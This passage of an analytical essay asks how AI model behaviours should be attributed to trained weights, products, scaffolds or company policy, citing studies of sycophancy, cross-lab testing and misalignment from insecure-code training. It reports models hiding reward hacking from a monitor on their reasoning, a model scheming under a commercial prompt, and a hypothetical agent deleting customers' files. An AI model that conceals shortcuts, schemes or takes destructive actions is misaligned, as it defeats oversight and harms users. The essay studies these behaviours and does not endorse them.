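Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, made a much stronger claim from less evidence. They gave 18 models 21 prompts, including one that asked for help with a flight to the "ice wall" at the edge of a flat Earth. Among nine large models, scores for resisting such false premises ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B to 0.25 for Grok 4. Models with similar reasoning scores differed greatly on this measure, and Pei and colleagues took this as strong evidence of "specific, deliberate training".

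Two of the nine large models came from OpenAI, and the other seven each came from a different company. When a company has only one model in the data, the developer's effect can't be separated from the model's own. Llama 3.1 405B had a perfect score here, while Meta's models came last for moral sycophancy in Bosnjakovic's study. The two studies used different tests and different models, and either difference could explain the contrast.

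The evidence that a difference reflects a deliberate choice is even weaker. One company may deliberately train its models against flattery, or another company's models may learn to flatter from user ratings that reward agreement, without anyone noticing. Either could produce the same difference in scores. The judge in this study was Claude Opus 4.1, which was also one of the two models with a perfect score, and a judge may favor answers that resemble its own.

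### The model, the product and the policy

"The developer did it" can refer to a trained model, to a product, or to a decision by the company. Each needs different evidence.

| What the claim is about | What it includes | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | The weights that training produced | Tests in several scaffolds and with several prompts |
| Product | The model with the company's own scaffold, system prompt and safeguards | Tests of the product as customers receive it |
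| Policy | What the company decided to encourage, forbid or tolerate | Records of the decision, and a comparison showing its effect |

Affonso's games provide evidence about trained models, because the prompts included none of the instructions that come with a finished product. Testing Codex with its built-in instructions gives evidence about a product instead.

When a company trains a model inside its own scaffold, the model is harder to separate from the product. The model may learn to expect particular tools and error messages, so that part of the product's design ends up in the weights. Running the model in another scaffold then tests how well the training carries over. The result matters to a customer who uses other software, but it may understate what the product can do. For example, DeepSWE leads Qwen3-32B at the suggested temperatures in R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE was trained in.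 Crediting that lead to the model alone, or to the scaffold alone, would ignore the effect of training the model in that scaffold.

A policy may also fail to produce the intended behavior. A company can forbid flattery and still release a model that flatters people, or get honest behavior from training designed for something else. Showing that a documented policy caused the behavior seen in tests therefore requires a comparison in which only the policy changes.

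Who runs the tests also matters. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed, which made the tests more informative about the models than about the products. The comparison was not exactly like-for-like, because each company had different access to the two sets of models and knew its own far better.

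A company may know which settings bring out its own models' best behavior, or it may have trained them against the tests it uses. But its tests may also target failures it found in its own models, which would make those models look worse. Suppose the true difference between company A's models and company B's is Δ, and each company's models gain f points when their own maker tests them. A's tests will show a difference of Δ + f and B's will show Δ − f, so the average of the two is Δ. Averaging works only if both companies measure the same behavior and f is the same for both. The 2025 exercise used two different sets of tests, but a future one could have both companies run a shared set on all the models.

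### Training changes as evidence of causes

The best evidence that a company's training caused a behavior is an experiment that changes one part of the training and holds the rest fixed. Google came close to such an experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts, known as reward hacking, earn a high score without properly doing the task. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

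A change during training doesn't show that the penalty caused it, because the model was learning many other things at the same time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a similar run for comparison, in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. In the run with the penalty, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

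This is much better evidence of a cause than any difference between Google's models and another company's. It also shows that training can cause behavior that isn't company policy, since Google's training produced the silence although nobody at Google had chosen it. Outsiders who saw only the finished model might have inferred that Google had deliberately tried to teach concealment.

However, Google analyzed a small run that was not part of any production model, so the result doesn't explain the behavior of a Gemini model that customers use. The second run was comparable but may not have been identical. With only one run of each kind, we also can't tell how much two runs would differ by chance.

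Chance can greatly affect the results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares open models trained on insecure code with versions trained on secure code. Earlier research had found that narrow training on insecure code can cause misconduct on unrelated subjects. Most models were trained twice with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples. A positive number in the table means the version trained on insecure code was less aligned.

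| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |

Of the 11 models with published results for two seeds, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a statistically significant increase in misalignment with both. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, misalignment rose with one seed and fell with the other. A training method can therefore cause a behavior in one company's model but not in another's, and a single training run may give a misleading result even for the model it used. The unit of replication here is the training run, as it was the town in Emergence World.

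A convincing experiment would start from one partly trained model and continue its training several times with the step in question and several times without it. Researchers would then test each resulting model in more than one scaffold, since the effect of training can depend on the scaffold, as it did for DeepSWE. Outsiders can run this experiment on open models, but only the developer can run it on closed ones, so claims about why one company's models behave differently will often depend on what that company publishes.

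### Answering for what a company ships

A company can be held responsible for its product before these questions are settled. Suppose a coding agent deletes customers' files, and an experiment attributes the deletions entirely to the interaction between its model and scaffold, each of which is safe when paired with others. The company is still responsible because it chose the combination, could have tested it, and can withdraw it. Customers usually can't see the system prompt or replace the scaffold, so they can do little to prevent the harm.

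The strength of this argument depends on who assembled the configuration. Hopman and colleagues found that a passage from the Comet browser's prompt led Gemini 3 Pro Preview to scheme in a scenario they had built. Google had trained the model, and another company had written the passage. If a business shipped a similar combination, that business would be most clearly responsible, because it could have tested the whole product. The model's developer would share some responsibility if ordinary commercial prompts often had this effect and the developer had neither checked for it nor warned its customers.

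No company can test every configuration, which is a reason to distinguish being answerable for a failure from being at fault for it. A company can owe its customers a repair, a warning or compensation for a failure that it could not reasonably have foreseen. Whether the company was also reckless depends on what it knew and which tests it skipped. The distinction matters more for open models, because anyone can retrain them and it would be unreasonable to hold the original developer answerable for every modified version.

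Even if companies must answer for interactions, separating the sources is useful because the source determines the remedy. If a sentence in the system prompt triggers the file deletions, the company can quickly remove it. If the trained model deletes files in many scaffolds, every business that uses the model needs a warning, including those that have never used the company's own product.

Responsibility for a configuration also has to cover updates. Affonso gives the example of a business that relies on GPT-4o Mini to deal with suppliers, then upgrades to GPT-5 Mini and expects the same behavior. By the published rates, the new model would defect about twice as often, in 94% of choices instead of 50%. Affonso says it would defect 33 times as often, but that figure comes from the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Even a doubling is a large change for a business to discover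 after upgrading, and the developer is best placed to measure it beforehand.
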